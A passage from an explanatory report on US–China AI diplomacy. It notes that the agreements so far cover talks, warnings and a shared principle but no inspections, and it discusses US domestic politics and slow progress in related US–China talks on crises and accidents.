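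The two governments have announced nothing that appears to give foreign inspectors access to a laboratory, a data centre or a military system. Their agreements cover talks, warnings and a shared principle. This fits both McGuire's view of what the relationship can support and Baker's suggestion that governments start small. The governments have not yet taken the first step that would distinguish between the two views, such as declaring how many chips each side has.

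Domestic politics may slow them. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the analyst Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. On AI, the Democratic win could also help, since some of the strongest calls for restraint come from Democrats such as Ansari.

Other talks between the United States and China suggest that agreeing on inspection would be slow. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting that year. It listed United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts as the subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, and did not mention AI. American and Chinese officers met twice in November to discuss crises and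 unsafe encounters. Their governments were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which would expose far less than an inspection, but progress was slow and officials in Washington disagreed about it.
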